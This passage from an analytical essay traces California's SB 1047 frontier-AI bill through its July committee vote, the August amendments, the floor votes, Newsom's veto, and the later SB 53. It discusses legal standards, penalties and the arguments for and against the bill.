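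It is less clear whether developers could have escaped the bill by leaving California. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that they could, and courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. But in an article, the law firm Foley & Lardner interpreted the July text as covering companies "training or providing" covered models in California. On that reading, a company that trained a model in Texas and sold access to it in San Francisco would still be covered. The company's lawyers might have argued that the duties before training, such as writing a safety protocol, did not apply to work done in Texas. That argument would have been harder to make about the duties that applied before release, at least for a release in California.

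Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden trade between states too heavily. This is in tension with the claim that a developer could avoid the bill by moving, since a law that applies only within California would be less of a burden on everyone else. The firm cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, for the principle that courts may strike down such laws. But California won that case, and the Court let the state keep its ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

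Both sides exaggerated what the economic evidence could show. Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. It also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built major new sites elsewhere, including Tesla and Apple. All of this happened before SB 1047 existed. It shows that companies sometimes leave or expand elsewhere, but not that a duty to test very large models would make them do so. Wiener's example of the privacy law has a similar weakness, because companies might tolerate one regulation and not another.

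The firm's better example was from Europe, where Meta had said it would not release a new AI model and Apple had said it might delay some AI features, both because of European regulation. Neither company had to move its headquarters. If Wiener was right that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, the obvious way to avoid it was to stop offering the model there. That would have been costly in what Wiener called the world's fifth-largest economy, and particularly strange for a company with its staff and many of its customers in San Francisco. A foreign developer of a free model would have had much less to lose.

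## The vote and the August amendments

Kalra seconded the motion to pass the bill and said he thought it struck the right balance. The motion was "do pass as amended", with a referral to the Appropriations Committee, so members were voting on the bill together with the enforcement and whistleblower changes Wiener had accepted that day.

The committee then placed the vote on call, holding it open so that absent members could vote later in the hearing. This mattered because a bill needs yes votes from a majority of the committee's whole membership, here seven of twelve, so not voting has the same effect on whether it passes as voting no. The final count was 9 to 1, with two members not voting.

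No roll call by name has turned up for this vote. CalMatters' transcript leaves out the roll calls, and LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) gives only totals. LegiScan lists the two missing votes as absences, but it also lists as absent the three Republicans who did not vote in the Privacy Committee in June, so the label may mean only that a member did not vote.

Names are available for the Assembly's later floor vote. Nine members of the Judiciary Committee voted for the bill on 28 August: Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Connolly, Haney, Kalra, Maienschein, McKinnor, Pacheco and Reyes. The July total was also nine, but that does not establish that the same members voted for the bill then, because it had changed considerably by August and members can change their minds. Patterson's criticism of the penalties in July does not establish how he voted in committee either.

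### The Appropriations Committee

On 3 July the Assembly formally adopted the Judiciary Committee's amendments and sent the bill on. This step was routine. The *Assembly Daily Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024) records the Assembly taking up one Senate bill after another, adopting the committee amendments to each, and ordering a new printing. Legislators then left for their summer recess.

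An appropriations committee is supposed to consider what a bill would cost the state and leave its merits to the policy committees. CalMatters reported that Anthony Portantino, while chairing the Senate's appropriations committee, told witnesses to keep to "the fiscal aspects" and not to reargue policy. SB 1047 would have required spending on the Frontier Model Division and its board, on CalCompute, and on enforcement by the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner.

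The Assembly Appropriations Committee puts bills on its suspense file if they would cost the state $150,000 or more a year. It put SB 1047 there on 7 August, at a hearing with 295 bills on the agenda, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The bill had already cleared the Senate's suspense file in May.

Bloomberg Law's *California Kills AI Bills but Social Media Restrictions Advance* (2023) described the two appropriations committees as deciding "swiftly and secretly" which expensive bills would survive. On 15 August 2024, the Assembly committee had 315 bills to decide. According to CalMatters' transcript, the chair, Buffy Wicks, warned that the state budget was tight, then read the decisions in alphabetical order by author, usually giving each bill a sentence or two. No one testified on individual bills.

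SB 1047 passed by 11 votes to 3, with amendments. Wiener's summary of the changes was public that day, but the amended text did not come out until 19 August. The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August.

Some of the changes were typical of a committee trying to save money. Wicks announced several amendments that day removing state agencies from other bills, and abolishing the Frontier Model Division was a similar change. Changing the standard of care for developers, however, had little to do with the state budget. Bennett and Stoica had each had two minutes to argue about the bill's legal standards before the Judiciary Committee, but the most important revision of those standards came later, through a committee that was not meant to debate them.

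### What changed in August

Wiener said in his press release of 15 August that he was responding to AI companies, academics and the open-source community. Anthropic had made the most specific requests. In a July letter, it asked him to abolish the Division, drop the rule on uniform prices, greatly narrow enforcement before any harm occurred, and let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic got much of what it asked for, but Wiener kept the requirement that cloud providers check their largest customers, which it had also wanted him to remove.

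The table compares the July text with the text sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which includes the amendments of 19 and 22 August.

| | 3 July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Annual certificate | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, without the perjury clause |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board | Nine-member board in the Government Operations Agency; no Division |
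| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Penalty of 10 or 30 percent of computing cost | No harm needed | Only after harm or theft, or with an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only after harm or theft, or with an imminent threat | No such condition |
| When fine-tuning creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
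| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Uniform price schedules | Required | Not required |

#### Perjury

Removing the perjury clause addressed the complaint from Bennett and others about criminal liability. Wiener still thought opponents had misrepresented the clause, but said civil penalties would be enough to deter lying.

That is doubtful, because another August change limited the large civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent threat. A developer that lied in its annual statement without immediately endangering anyone would apparently not have owed them. The bill also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol if they violated the state's unfair competition law or another state law. The Attorney General could have used those laws, but their penalties were not designed for companies spending $100 million on a model.

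#### The Frontier Model Division

The amendments gave most of the Division's work to existing bodies. Developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. The Government Operations Agency would write the rules for auditors and update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force.

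The board grew from five members to nine. It kept its seats for the open-source community and the AI industry and gained experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

The final text gave the state a smaller role but required developers to disclose more to the public. Under the July text, developers had to send their safety protocols to the state. The final text also required them to publish the protocols and the auditors' reports, with redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could request the unredacted versions.

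#### Reasonable care

The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance", an unfamiliar standard, with "reasonable care", which courts have applied in negligence cases for well over a century. This made it harder to argue, as Bennett had, that developers had to guarantee the safety of their models.

The final text listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
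- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. Under the July text, the Division would have proposed jury instructions that included a similar comparison between developers. Putting the comparison in the statute gave developers more notice of how a court would judge them. It also meant a company's legal position would depend partly on its competitors, so a mediocre protocol might look adequate if everyone else's was worse.

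The change did not affect the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a careful developer that misjudged the risk could still have broken the law. A court might have avoided this result by treating a risk as unreasonable only if a careful developer would have recognised it, but the bill did not require that reading.

#### Lawsuits before harm

The August changes partly addressed Patterson's complaint about heavy-handed penalties. The penalties stayed at 10 and 30 percent, but the Attorney General could now seek them only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Cluster operators and auditors faced much lower limits, starting at $50,000, with a maximum of $10 million for related violations.

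The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes this as a limit on enforcement before harm occurs. That is true of penalties, but the final text made injunctions easier to seek by dropping the July requirement of harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court, before anyone was hurt, to make a developer carry out its safety tests.

I would not call this simply a weakening of the bill, then.

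 The change made violations cheaper for developers that had harmed nobody, but it gave the state an earlier chance to stop them.

Wiener had told Patterson in July that a developer could be sued only if it broke the rules and a catastrophe followed. The August text came closer to that description but did not match it, because a penalty required harm but not a catastrophe, and an injunction required no harm.

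#### Fine-tuning

Andreessen Horowitz had objected that, without a minimum cost for fine-tuning, cheaper computing would make startups subject to the law. The final text added a minimum of $10 million, adjusted for inflation.

The new minimum would probably have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, three times the minimum. The protection would have mattered once computing prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, or if the Government Operations Agency had lowered the computing threshold, since the agency could not also change the dollar figure.

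The amendment also seems to have introduced a mistake. The final text defined a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible, only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, the usual case and the one that had worried the Privacy Committee's staff. The Legislature almost certainly did not intend this, since the bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modification.

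### Who still objected

The amendments mostly won over Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was substantially improved and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's sponsors continued to support it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Hinton said that the law needed "real teeth".

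OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill the same day as Amodei's letter. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments window dressing. Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it reached him, and Nancy Pelosi announced her opposition a day later.

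The August amendments could not satisfy critics who objected to a state law of this kind. They also did little to address Stoica's main concern, because the bill could still have stopped a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

The Chamber of Commerce continued to argue that companies would leave. In an economic analysis on the Chamber's website, Encina Advisors (2024) pointed out that California had 32 of the 50 companies on *Forbes*'s list of promising private AI firms, and that those 32 had received 91.1 percent of the funding. It suggested that companies could find other states attractive because costs were lower there and some already had clusters of AI companies. The figures show how much California had to lose, but not that the bill would have caused the loss, and such a concentration of companies is itself a reason to stay.

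### The floor votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to the bill history on the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy. The same day, Ghaffary (2024) reported a vote of 41 to 9 in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15.

The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add or change votes after the result is announced, as long as they do not alter the outcome. Ghaffary's figure of 41 is exactly the number needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat Assembly, so it was probably an early count. One member switching sides would explain the difference between 49 to 15 and 48 to 16.

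At least two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Mathis said it was time for Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by an official count of 30 to 9. The press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* lists the vote as 29 to 9.

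At the July hearing, Patterson had asked about Newsom's view of the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether they involved a high-risk setting or sensitive data.

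Newsom was right that a model could be dangerous and still cost less than $100 million. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a highly capable model, and said its final training run had cost under $6 million. But this is a better argument for covering more models than for covering none, and extending the bill to cheaper models would have regulated the startups that Newsom also wanted to protect. His point about uses fits better with the Chamber's position that the law should focus on the people who deploy AI.

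The Legislature did not try to override the veto. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### What returned in SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a different approach, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

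SB 53 met far less resistance. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 12 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and it first passed the Senate 37 to 0.

A later law revived several parts of SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's office highlighted published safety protocols, reports of the most serious incidents, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The Attorney General again enforces the law, and the computing threshold is again 10^26 operations. The whistleblower protection is narrower than in SB 1047, mainly covering employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047, but the new deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

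SB 53 did not bring back the provisions that had caused most of the argument about liability. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no shutdown requirement. Cloud providers do not have to check their customers. Wiener removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost to train.

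SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow their own published rules, and release summaries of their assessments when they deploy a new model. This is close to the test-and-report approach Patterson suggested in July 2024.
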